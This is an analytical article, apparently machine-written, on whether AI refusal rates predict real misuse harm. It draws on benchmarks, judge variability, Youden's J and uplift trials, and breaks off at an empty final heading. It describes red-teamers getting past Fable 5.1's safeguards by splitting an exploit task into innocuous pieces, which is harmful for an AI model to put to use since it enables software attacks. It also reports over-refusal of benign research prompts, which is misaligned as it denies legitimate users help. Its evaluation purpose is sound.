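# Refusal rate as a surrogate endpoint for real-world misuse harm

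## Refusal rates and surrogate endpoints

A refusal rate is the share of a fixed set of requests that an AI model declines to answer, as scored by a stated rule. The companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, publish refusal rates for requests for things that would help someone do harm, such as instructions for a weapon, a fraudulent email, or code for breaking into a computer. Readers often take a higher rate to mean that less harm will follow. They are then treating the refusal rate as what doctors call a surrogate endpoint, a convenient measure that stands in for the outcome people care about. Doctors learned to be careful with surrogate endpoints after several drugs improved them while patients gained nothing or died sooner.

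### What produces a refusal

A refusal is a response in which a model declines to give what the user asked for. It can be a single sentence, or an explanation followed by an offer of something safer. After its first round of training, on text from the internet and other sources, a model has no settled habit of refusing and continues whatever text it receives. Developers then train it to refuse. They show it harmful requests paired with good refusals and adjust its internal parameters to make similar replies more likely. Then they have it write its own replies and reward the ones that human or automated graders prefer. This training makes refusals more likely but doesn't guarantee them, so the same request in different words can get a different answer.

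Refusals can also come from filters, usually called classifiers, which are separate programs that read the user's message, the model's answer or both. A filter estimates the probability that the exchange belongs to a forbidden category, and the system steps in if that estimate is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful exchanges but also more innocent ones. Anthropic set its filters conservatively when it launched Fable 5, a model for general use, in June 2026. According to its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, queries on some topics go to a less capable model instead, and the filters sometimes catch harmless requests and trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. A user can therefore receive a refusal that the main model didn't produce. Developers can also change a model's behavior with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions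 that the model reads before the conversation starts.

All of these are safeguards, which are anything that stops or limits harmful help. Account bans are safeguards too, though they never show up as refusals. A safeguard change is a single change to any of these measures, such as another round of refusal training, a new threshold or a rewritten system prompt. OpenAI made one before it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company as saying that it adjusted the model's refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after tests showed weaker resistance to jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its safeguards.

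### From a list of prompts to a percentage

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed way of scoring them, so that two models, or one model before and after a change, face the same test. To build one for harmful requests, the makers list the kinds of help they want a model to withhold, often from the developer's own usage policy, and write or collect prompts under each heading. They send every prompt to the model and keep the replies. A judge, which may be a person, a program or another model, labels each reply as a refusal or not. With *n* prompts, and *r*ᵢ equal to 1 when the judge labels reply *i* a refusal and 0 otherwise, the refusal rate is

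*R* = (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ) / *n*.

Judges make errors, and a stricter or looser scoring rule gives a different *R* for the same replies. A model can also get a perfect score by declining everything. Developers guard against this with a second set of prompts that raise the same sensitive subjects for legitimate reasons, and they count declining one of these as an over-refusal.

How much evidence a good score provides depends on how common the failure is. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated this for a model that gives no harmful replies to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a public list of harmful prompts. The calculation compares the hypothesis that the model gives harmful replies at a certain rate with the hypothesis that the rate is half as high. If the higher rate is 1 in 100, the result multiplies the odds in favor of the lower rate by almost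 14. If the higher rate is 1 in 1,000, it multiplies them by only 1.3. A few hundred prompts can therefore give solid evidence about frequent failures but almost none about rare ones. Even then, the evidence is about how often the model gives harmful replies, not what people do with them.

### How developers report refusals

Developers put most of these figures in a system card, a long document of test results that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is a good example. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is for the general public and has additional filters for biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for vetted users and has looser filters.

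Anthropic tested the model with single harmful prompts across 16 policy areas in seven languages, including Arabic and Russian. It reports a "harmless response rate", the share of prompts for which the reply did not facilitate the requested harm. This measure is slightly broader than a refusal rate because it also counts replies that steer the user somewhere safe. Anthropic measured the over-refusal rate with benign prompts in the same areas and languages. It ran both sets of prompts without a system prompt and again with the system prompt from claude.ai, its consumer website.

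| Model | Harmless responses, bare model | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Over-refusal, bare model | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

Without the claude.ai system prompt, Fable 5.1 failed on 5.33% of the harmful prompts, compared with 3.66% for Opus 5, Anthropic's previous release. Anthropic attributes most of that gap to questions about illegal drugs, where the model tended to decline the explicit request but then give closely related practical details. Adding the system prompt as a safeguard reduced the failure rate to 0.47% but introduced a few over-refusals.

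Anthropic measured both columns of harmless responses with its additional production safeguards, including the filters, switched off, so the percentages describe the model rather than the product customers use. It tests the filters separately, and Fable 5.1's filters reached the maximum score on the test of harmful cybersecurity requests. To test longer conversations, Anthropic has another Claude model play a user who works gradually toward a harmful goal, following a persona and tactics written by policy experts. The newest of these tests, on covert influence campaigns, has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each and counts partial help toward the harmful goal as a failure.

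The next model in the line, Fable 5.2, came out in November 2026 with its own card. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi found that some harmlessness scores had slipped noticeably, but thought most were still very high. thezvi also suspected that the model's responses were often right when they conflicted with the scoring rubric.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) observes that the major laboratories report benchmark results, including refusal tests, when they release new models, and present them as indicators of progress on safety. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI supports its claim that the model is significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios by citing safer handling of unsafe requests and fewer unnecessary refusals of harmless ones. Developers also use these results when deciding whether to release a model. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just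 published a new safety report on AI development* quotes OpenAI as using such evaluations internally as "one part of our decision-making about model safety and deployment". Safeguards more broadly carry even more weight in release decisions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards as the reason Fable can be released to all users.

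OpenAI built its main benchmark of disallowed content from difficult cases in real use, because models were scoring near the top of the older one, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Developers do not always treat more refusals as more protection. In early testing, Anthropic's filters blocked about 55% fewer requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and the company says the safeguards are just as robust, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Both can be true. Filters in ordinary use block harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so the total can fall because fewer harmless requests are blocked. A refusal rate on a fixed list of harmful prompts avoids that ambiguity, but it does not measure how much harm the refusals prevent.

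### Surrogate and true endpoints

In a clinical trial, an endpoint is what researchers measure to decide whether a treatment worked. The true endpoint is the outcome that matters in itself, such as how patients feel, how they function or whether they survive. Researchers use a surrogate endpoint in its place because it is quicker, cheaper or easier to observe.

Blood pressure is a familiar surrogate endpoint. High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, and people take drugs for it to prevent later harm such as strokes. Sustained high pressure damages the arteries that supply the brain, and over the years some of them block or burst, so a drug that lowers the pressure should prevent some strokes. Large trials that followed patients long enough for strokes to occur have confirmed this for several classes of drug, and regulators now accept a fall in blood pressure as grounds for approving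 a new blood pressure drug.

The attraction of the surrogate is easiest to see in numbers. Suppose that one patient in a hundred has a stroke each year, and that a new drug would prevent a quarter of those strokes. A trial compares a treated group with an untreated one. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

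patients, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the yearly risks without and with the drug. With 0.01 and 0.0075 that comes to about 22,000 people per group, each of them followed for a year. Now suppose the same drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points, in patients whose readings have a standard deviation of 15. The equivalent calculation gives 36 people per group, and a few weeks may be long enough. True endpoints can be so rare, so slow or so expensive to observe that the choice is between a surrogate and no trial at all.

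Measuring a surrogate does not establish its link to the outcome. Patients with lower blood pressure have fewer strokes, but this does not show that a given drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, because the drug may have other effects on the body. Medicine has formal criteria for trusting a surrogate, and they require much more than correlation.

### Mapping one onto the other

Harm from AI misuse is hard to measure directly for the same reasons that lead medical researchers to use surrogate endpoints, and some of those reasons are stronger for AI. Biological attacks are so rare that a developer could count them for years without learning anything. Fraud is common, but developers don't see it happen, and victims seldom know whether a model wrote the message. Researchers also wouldn't be allowed to give some would-be attackers a safeguarded model and others an unguarded one, then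 count the victims. Refusal rates are easier to measure because a benchmark needs only a list of prompts and a judge to grade the responses.

Kaur also makes the medical comparison, and concludes from it that a proxy supports claims about the real outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the target population. The parts of the comparison correspond as follows.

| In medicine | In AI misuse |
|---|---|
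| Drug | Safeguard change |
| Patient | Would-be misuser |
| Marker, such as blood pressure | Refusal rate |
| Survival | Harm prevented |

The medical analogy is loose, most of all in the second row, because people trying to misuse a model want its safeguards to fail and adapt to them, while patients want their treatment to work. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, spent about 74 hours trying to make the model reproduce attacks on software with publicly known flaws. When the testers stated their objective, the safeguards blocked them. So in ten sessions they split the task into pieces that looked defensive or educational and never showed the model the target or the overall goal. Four of those sessions ended with a working attack, after a second, weaker model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic points out that every success took a lot of manual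 work, and it expects that weaker models could have got comparable results without Fable's help. Even so, the testers changed their approach to get around the safeguards, and blood vessels don't do that in response to a drug. A closer medical parallel might be an antibiotic, because bacteria evolve resistance to it.

A drug trial can record treatment, marker and outcome in one person, because the patient who takes the drug is the one who lives or dies. A safeguard acts on the misuser but is meant to protect other people, who may never have used the model, and no single record links the misuser to the person harmed.

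The comparison in the third row is also loose. A nurse measures blood pressure in the patient, whereas a refusal rate comes from a list of prompts compiled by the developer or another researcher, and may not involve any misusers. Vaccaro and colleagues call such tests "in-vitro", like testing a drug on cells in a dish. They want researchers to study people working with a model instead, and to measure uplift, which is how much better someone can carry out a harmful task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have.

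Refusal rate could still prove to be a valid surrogate, as blood pressure did after starting out as an unproven marker. The claude.ai system prompt cut Fable 5.1's failures on harmful prompts to about an eleventh, but that figure alone doesn't justify concluding that the model now does an eleventh of the harm. When a safeguard change raises the refusal rate, we may be able to draw a smaller conclusion about harm, or none.

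## What a refusal rate measures

Refusal rates are seldom checked the way a hospital laboratory checks a new blood test, by confirming that it responds to the right substance and gives the same reading when the same sample is run again. A related measure, the attack success rate, is the share of attempts to extract harmful help that work. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions drawn from attack success rates about which system is safer rest on comparisons between unlike tests, or on numbers that don't capture the property they are supposed to measure. A refusal rate is close to the share of attempts that fail, and it has the same problems.

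### The parts of the fraction

With several tries per prompt, the formula for the refusal rate becomes

*R* = (replies that the judge labels as refusals) / (number of prompts × tries per prompt).

The system prompt doesn't appear in the fraction, but it affects every reply the judge reads. A tester can therefore get a different *R* from the same model by changing the requests, the system prompt, the judge or the number of tries.

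A refusal rate depends on which requests are tested, because models refuse some subjects much more readily than others. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested small models that anyone can download and found that requests for copyrighted text got a full answer 45.9% of the time, more than any other category. Adding more of these requests to a list would lower the refusal rate. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, compared jailbreak attempts based on two public lists of harmful requests, using the same model and judge for both. The model failed to refuse 58.1% of the attempts from one list and 42.8% from the other. Adjusting for the different subjects the lists cover reduced the gap from 15.3 points to 11.4, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

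System prompts can have a much larger effect. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) put 36 protein-design questions to five models under four system prompts. Amazon's Nova Pro refused none of the questions under three of the prompts, but refused 86.7% of the time under the fourth, which told it to refuse when in doubt. Only two thirds of the questions involved a dangerous organism or toxin, so Nova Pro must have refused at least 60% of the harmless ones under that prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 refused between 94.4% and 100% of the time under all four prompts.

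The refusal rate also depends on the judge. Bin Safi gave the same 900 replies and scoring rules to eight AI judges, and the resulting refusal rates ranged from 38.6% to 61.6%. On replies from a second model, one judge labeled none as compliant, while the reference judge labeled 128 as compliant. The two still agreed on 78% of the replies, because most were refusals and both judges could recognize those. A judge can therefore miss every case of compliance and still agree with the reference judge on most replies.

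Results from the same judge can also vary with its instructions. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of the instructions for a single judge and applied them to six models' replies to 400 harmful requests. Changing only the wording moved the measured rate of harmful replies by up to 24.2 percentage points. The effect was largest for copyright and absent for harassment, and the ranking of the models mostly stayed the same. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges do better on explicit harms such as violence than on advice in regulated fields such as finance.

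A judge's labeling errors can inflate a refusal rate. In Weidener and colleagues' system-prompt experiment, one judge labeled long technical answers as "non-responsive". Under a definition that counted non-responsive replies as refusals, DeepSeek R1 appeared to refuse 93.3% of questions when it had no system prompt. Without the non-responsive replies, the rate was 15.0%.

The number of tries matters because models generate text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. Larsen sent each of 876 harmful prompts to four models 20 times, at several temperatures. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts received different labels on different tries. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single try matched the verdict from all 20 about 92.5% of the time. The judge caused some of this instability, since replacing it cut the share of prompts with mixed labels for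 that model from 32% to 27.3%. The models had 7 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent.

Running each prompt several times makes an average refusal rate more precise, but some tests count a prompt as a failure if the model answers it on any try. Under that rule, a model that refuses a prompt 95% of the time has a 95% chance of passing with one try but only a 36% chance with 20, since 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. This stricter count is closer to what a persistent user would experience.

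These errors distort comparisons between developers more than comparisons within one developer's tests. When Anthropic runs Fable 5.1 with and without the claude.ai system prompt on the same requests with the same judge, most of the errors affect both figures, so the difference between them is more reliable than either figure alone. If another company reports a rate five points higher, the difference could easily be due to its judge.

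### RefusalBench and Youden's *J*

Even with all of those choices fixed, a refusal rate can rank models misleadingly. The clearest example is RefusalBench, which Weidener and colleagues ran in May 2026. It has 141 prompts about protein design, arranged in 47 matched triples. The prompts in a triple ask for the same kind of work, such as designing a molecule that binds tightly to a protein, but the protein differs. The benign version uses an ordinary human protein. The borderline version uses one from a serious pathogen, such as the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, and the dual-use version uses a toxin or a protein from an organism under the strictest controls. "Dual-use" means the work could serve either legitimate research or a weapon.

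The researchers sent every prompt five times to each of 19 models, with a short system prompt that described the model as a helpful research assistant. Three AI judges from companies with no stake in the result labeled most of the replies by majority vote, and a separate pair judged one model added late. The possible labels were full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal (dodging the task), direct refusal, and empty or irrelevant. The published tables count both direct and indirect refusals, but the methods section gives a different definition, so anyone repeating the study would have to choose between the two definitions.

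On identical prompts, refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. The average rate across all models rose with the danger of the protein, from 20.0% to 33.6% to 41.8%. But Kimi also refused 91.5% of the benign prompts, so its high refusal rate is little evidence that it can tell dangerous work from ordinary work.

Weidener and colleagues measured that ability with Youden's *J*, a statistic from diagnostic medicine. For a medical test, *J* is the share of sick people who test positive minus the share of healthy people who do. For refusals it becomes

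*J* = (share of harmful requests refused) − (share of harmless requests refused).

A model scores 1 if it refuses every harmful request and no harmless ones, and 0 if it refuses both kinds at the same rate, whether it refuses all requests, half of them or none.

Two hypothetical models each receive 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. Model A refuses 90 of the harmful requests and 80 of the harmless ones, so its refusal rate is 170/200, or 85%, and its *J* is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. Model B refuses 70 harmful requests and 5 harmless ones, so its refusal rate is 37.5% and its *J* is 0.65. Model A has the higher refusal rate but a much lower *J*, because each refusal of a harmless request raises the refusal rate and lowers *J*.

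The same reversal appears in the real results. The last column shows refusals on a separate set of 15 openly harmful prompts, which any well-behaved model should refuse.

| Model | All prompts | Benign | Dual-use | *J* | Openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.234 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.667 | 100% |
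| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.298 | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.132 | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.004 | 1.3% |

Kimi ranks first by refusal rate but 13th by *J*, while Grok rises from seventh to first. A safeguard change can raise the refusal rate mainly by blocking benign prompts. From Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7, the overall rate rose by 16 points, but Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, and 21 of the 23 prompts that only 4.7 refused were benign. These extra refusals hinder researchers doing legitimate work. Most of the Claude refusals appear to come from Anthropic's filters, so the scores describe the service a customer gets rather than the model alone.

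One weakness of *J* is that it treats refusing a harmless request as just as bad as answering a harmful one. Someone who considers one harmful answer about a dangerous pathogen far worse than many refusals of biologists' legitimate questions would choose Opus 4.6 over Grok, even though Opus has the lower *J*. Another is that the score depends on which requests count as harmful. The dual-use prompts all have a plausible research purpose, and refusing them isn't always right. If the 15 openly harmful prompts replace them in the formula, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's *J* rises from 0.132 to 0.922.

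The panel also predates today's models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the table isn't a sound basis for choosing a model now. But the rankings diverge for an arithmetic reason that applies to any model.

### The missing harmless requests

Calculating *J* requires harmless requests, which many jailbreak tests don't include. These tests typically rewrite harmful requests in an unusual format, send them to the model and report how often it refuses. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models with 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes, sending both sets first in plain text and then in the same unusual format.

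In plain text, Llama 3.1 8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. In the odd format it refused 99% of both. A test with only harmful requests would have shown the 99% refusal rate, but not whether the model recognizes harm in any format or refuses anything in the odd one. Qwen2.5-7B refused a similar share of the harmful requests in the odd format, 91%, but only 30% of the harmless ones. The difference between the harmful and harmless refusal rates in that format, which equals *J*, was 0.00 for Llama and 0.61 for Qwen.

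One could defend Llama's behavior on the grounds that few legitimate users write in that format. Zhang and colleagues take no position on this, and their point holds either way, because the usual score can't show which behavior a model has. It can also miss an improvement. They tested successive stages of the safety training for Tülu 3, whose developers released the intermediate versions. From the first stage to the last, refusals of harmless requests in the odd format fell from 79% to 48%, while refusals of harmful ones went from 99% to 94%, a change that could be due to chance. A developer looking only at the harmful requests would have seen no progress, or perhaps a slight decline.

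The study covers only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and most of its evidence comes from one format. In a second format, Llama kept a gap of 0.18, so the collapse isn't always total, even for that model.

The researchers also found problems with their judges. One was meant to detect successful attacks, but it classified 61% to 70% of ordinary replies to harmless plain-text requests as successes, even though those requests contained no attack. It was mostly detecting that the model had answered, so they published no attack success rates. That error makes models look more dangerous than they are, but six of the 12 measurement faults they list make models look safer. Zhang and colleagues think this is because a broken test tends to show that no attack succeeded, and people don't look for bugs when the result is good.

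Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 reports over-refusal beside its results on harmful requests. For the model with the claude.ai system prompt, subtracting the over-refusal rate from the harmful-request result gives about 0.99. This isn't comparable with the RefusalBench figures, which are all far lower. Anthropic wrote its own prompts and switched its filters off, whereas RefusalBench tested older models with the filters running, on a subject where those filters are especially strict.

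### Refusing less and being safer

With GPT-5, OpenAI moved away from the assumption that a reply is either a refusal or an answer, and that refusal is the safe choice for harmful requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem with the company's earlier training, which taught models to decide from the request whether to help fully or decline. When a question about igniting fireworks from a distance was worded neutrally, o3 gave detailed technical help, but it refused to provide the same information when the wording sounded slightly more suspicious.

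Safe-completion training scores the answer instead of the request. During training, one grading model rates how well each reply follows the safety policy, *s*, and another rates how helpful it is, *h*. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the model's reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*.

In an example with invented scores, dangerous step-by-step instructions might get *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, for a reward of 0. A curt refusal might get *h* = 0.2 and *s* = 1, for a reward of 0.2. A reply that leaves out the dangerous details but explains the general principles and suggests a safe alternative might get *h* = 0.7 and *s* = 1, for a reward of 0.7. The model therefore learns to give as much help as the policy allows. The policy still requires a refusal if a user states an intention to hurt someone.

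The researchers compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking on about 9,000 sensitive prompts from real ChatGPT use. GPT-5 Thinking's share of safe replies was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. On a separate set of prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Automated graders produced those figures, but human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy also found GPT-5 Thinking safer, rating 90% of its replies safe and 85% of o3's.

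GPT-5 differs from o3 in more than its safety training, so the team also trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in that training. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts. On malicious prompts, it was about equally safe and much more helpful, because it replaced flat refusals with warnings and safe alternatives. It did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity, although the researchers think the extra failures were probably minor. OpenAI was evaluating its own method, and the controlled result is more modest than the headline one. Even so, it shows that a model can give fewer flat refusals without becoming less safe overall.

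A refusal rate is a poor measure of such a model, because when a reply withholds the details but gives general advice, one judge may call it a refusal and another an answer. In RefusalBench, nine of the 18 leading models refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts but gave partial help on at least a tenth of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave partial help on 64.3%. Some of those replies may be good safe completions and others may be dangerous instructions with a warning attached, so someone has to read them to tell which they are.

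### What a clean result proves

Suppose that the requests, the judge and the scoring are all sound, and that a model gives no harmful reply to any prompt on the list. Kaur's comparison of a riskier model with a safer one, which found that such a result is good evidence only about common failures, rests on a short formula. Call their rates of harmful replies *p*ᵤ and *p*ₛ. If the prompts are independent, the chance that a model with rate *p* gets through *n* of them without a harmful reply is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Dividing the chance for the riskier model by the chance for the safer one gives the likelihood ratio

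Λ = [(1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₛ)]ⁿ.

We update our beliefs by multiplying the odds that the model is the riskier one by the ratio Λ. A ratio near 0 is strong evidence that the model is the safer one, and a ratio of 1 is no evidence either way.

For AdvBench, *n* is again 520, and we assume that *p*ₛ is half of *p*ᵤ. If *p*ᵤ is 1%, the riskier model has a 0.5% chance of a clean result (0.99⁵²⁰) and the safer one has a 7.4% chance (0.995⁵²⁰), so Λ is about 0.07. If we started at even odds, a clean result would leave a 7% chance that the model is the riskier one. If *p*ᵤ is 0.1%, the chances of a clean result are 59% and 77%, so Λ is 0.77 and the same starting odds would leave a 44% chance.

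| Riskier model's rate | Harmful replies expected in 520 prompts | Λ for a clean result | Prompts needed for Λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.2 | 0.07 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 0.52 | 0.77 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 0.052 | 0.97 | 46,049 |

The pattern follows from the expected number of harmful replies, shown in the second column. At a rate of 1% we would expect about five, so seeing none is strong evidence that the true rate is lower. At 0.1% we would expect about half of one, so a clean result is likely whichever model we have. The clean result does support, with 95% confidence, a rate below about 0.57%, or one in 174, on prompts like these. That may be low enough for rude jokes, but not for instructions that could help someone start an epidemic.

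These figures are optimistic, because benchmark prompts are often variations on a few templates. If 520 prompts come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they carry roughly as much information as 274 independent ones.

Another remedy is to have a skilled team try to break the model. This can provide far more evidence than a fixed list of prompts, provided the team's methods work much better on unsafe models than on safe ones. Kaur gives the example of a campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe drop by a factor of nine. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to match that when the riskier rate is 0.1%. If the campaign would break 90% of both, its failure would leave the odds unchanged because, as with *J*, the evidence depends on the difference between the two rates.

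A model that gives harmful replies only to a kind of request missing from the prompt list will get a perfect score, however long the list is. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Those queries came mostly from ordinary users, so the benchmarks might still resemble what attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

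## What counts as misuse harm

Misuse harm is the injury or loss that people cause by using a model to do wrong. It is the true endpoint that a refusal rate would have to predict. Discussions of AI risk often conflate four successive stages: a harmful answer, uplift to the person who gets it, an attempt at misuse, and the harm itself.

### From an answer to a victim

A harmful answer is a reply that gives help the developer wanted the model to withhold. Uplift is what that help adds to what the person could already do with other tools. An attempt is a real effort to do harm, and harm done is what the victims suffer if the attempt succeeds.

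Suppose a user asks for an email that looks like a bank's security warning, and the model gives a harmful answer by writing a good one. If the user could have copied an equally good email from an old scam, the answer provides no uplift. If the user runs a company's security training, no attempt at fraud follows. If a fraudster sends the email to a thousand people and spam filters stop every copy, there is an attempt but no harm. Fraud can also cause harm without a harmful answer from a model, as it did before chatbots existed.

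The expected harm that a model adds in a year is a product:

*H* = *N* × *q* × *d* × *S*.

Here *N* is the number of attempts, *q* is the chance that the person making an attempt gets the model's help, *d* is how much that help adds to the chance of success, and *S* is the average harm when an attempt succeeds. If *p*₀ is the chance that an attempt would succeed without the model, the total harm from all attempts is *N* × *S* × (*p*₀ + *q* × *d*).

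The table uses invented numbers for one kind of fraud. Unaided attempts succeed 10% of the time, and a new safeguard cuts the chance of getting help from 50% to 5%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of obtaining help | 50% | 5% |
| Added chance of success | 1 point | 1 point |
| Loss per successful fraud | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Harm the model adds | $50,000 | $5,000 |
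| Harm from all attempts | $1,050,000 | $1,005,000 |

The safeguard removes 90% of the harm the model adds but only about 4% of the total, because 100 of the frauds would have succeeded without any help. The second figure depends heavily on how often unaided attempts succeed. If only 0.1% of them did and everything else stayed the same, the safeguard would cut the expected number of successful frauds by 75%, from 6 to 1.5.

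Refusals mainly affect *q*. A refusal rate counts replies to a fixed list of prompts, while *q* covers everything a determined person does over days or weeks, including rewording the request, so *q* isn't just one minus the refusal rate. Multiplying averages also works only if the factors are unrelated. If the people who are best at getting past refusals also gain the most from the help, the model adds more harm than the formula gives. The number of attempts can also change, since easy help may tempt people who would never have tried alone.

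### Uplift as a ratio and as a difference

The formula needs uplift as a difference, *d* = *p*₁ − *p*₀, where *p*₁ is the chance of success with the model's help. Vaccaro and colleagues describe uplift in words as a marginal increase, which sounds like a difference, but the measure they propose is a ratio:

*U* = *p*₁ / *p*₀.

Researchers like the ratio because it is easy to read and has no units, so they can use it to compare a study that scores accuracy with one that counts items finished per minute.

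The ratio becomes misleading when the baseline is close to zero. If a model raises someone's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, *U* is 10 and *d* is 0.009 percentage points. If it raises the chance from 40% to 60%, *U* is 1.5 but *d* is 20 percentage points. Over 1,000 attempts with the model's help, the tenfold uplift adds 0.09 successes and the 1.5-fold uplift adds 200.

When nobody succeeds unaided, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that calls for the highest level of scrutiny, because the model has made a task possible for someone who couldn't do it before. That is reasonable for weapons that could kill thousands, since a tiny *d* times an enormous *S* can still be large. But the difference captures that too, and a small trial can produce an infinite ratio by luck. If the true unaided success rate is 5%, a control group of ten people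 has a 60% chance of having no successes, in which case a single success in the aided group makes the ratio infinite.

Vaccaro and colleagues list earlier trials, including four that reported ratios of scores for written work. In two of them, Anthropic found ratios of 2.1 and 2.5 for people drafting plans to acquire biological weapons. The ratio was 0.94 in a trial with 15 teams planning attacks and 1.15 in an OpenAI trial with 100 participants, and neither result was statistically significant. A plan with twice the score isn't necessarily twice as likely to succeed, and may have no chance of success at all.

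### Beginners in a real laboratory

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. This did not show whether a beginner could use such a model to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do, as a researcher who worked on the trial that followed points out in a post for METR (2026), an AI evaluation group.

The nonprofit Active Site ran a randomized trial to measure how much LLMs help novices with laboratory biology (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It recruited 153 adults, four in five of them undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet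 alone. Participants worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

Together, the tasks resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They were proxy tasks, meaning safe tasks that need the same skills as a harmful one. The virus participants had to produce isn't known to cause disease. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling two specified loops of DNA, and producing the virus in cells. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had made them.

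Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the true effect could be a large reduction in success or more than a doubling. If two more people in the model group had finished, the ratio would have been about 1.2. Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. They calculate that, with so few people finishing, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

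They therefore ran a further analysis that pooled all five tasks, including a warm-up exercise in measuring small volumes of liquid and a final task in measuring RNA. It estimated that the models raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the planned comparison. Other results also suggest a benefit, though. In the cell task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that a large effect is unlikely and that the models may have helped modestly. That seems fair for the models and people tested, as long as a modest benefit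 can include a doubling of the success rate.

The trial ran the models without their safety classifiers, so it tested the value of their help rather than the value of refusing it. It tried to estimate *d* in the formula for people who could get most of what they asked for. If *d* is small, even perfectly reliable refusals can't prevent much harm by that route. But the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it split the process into separate tasks. Its estimate of *d* therefore covers only parts of the work, and a complete weapons project could be much harder or could benefit from help at other points.

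### Clumsy hands or bad advice

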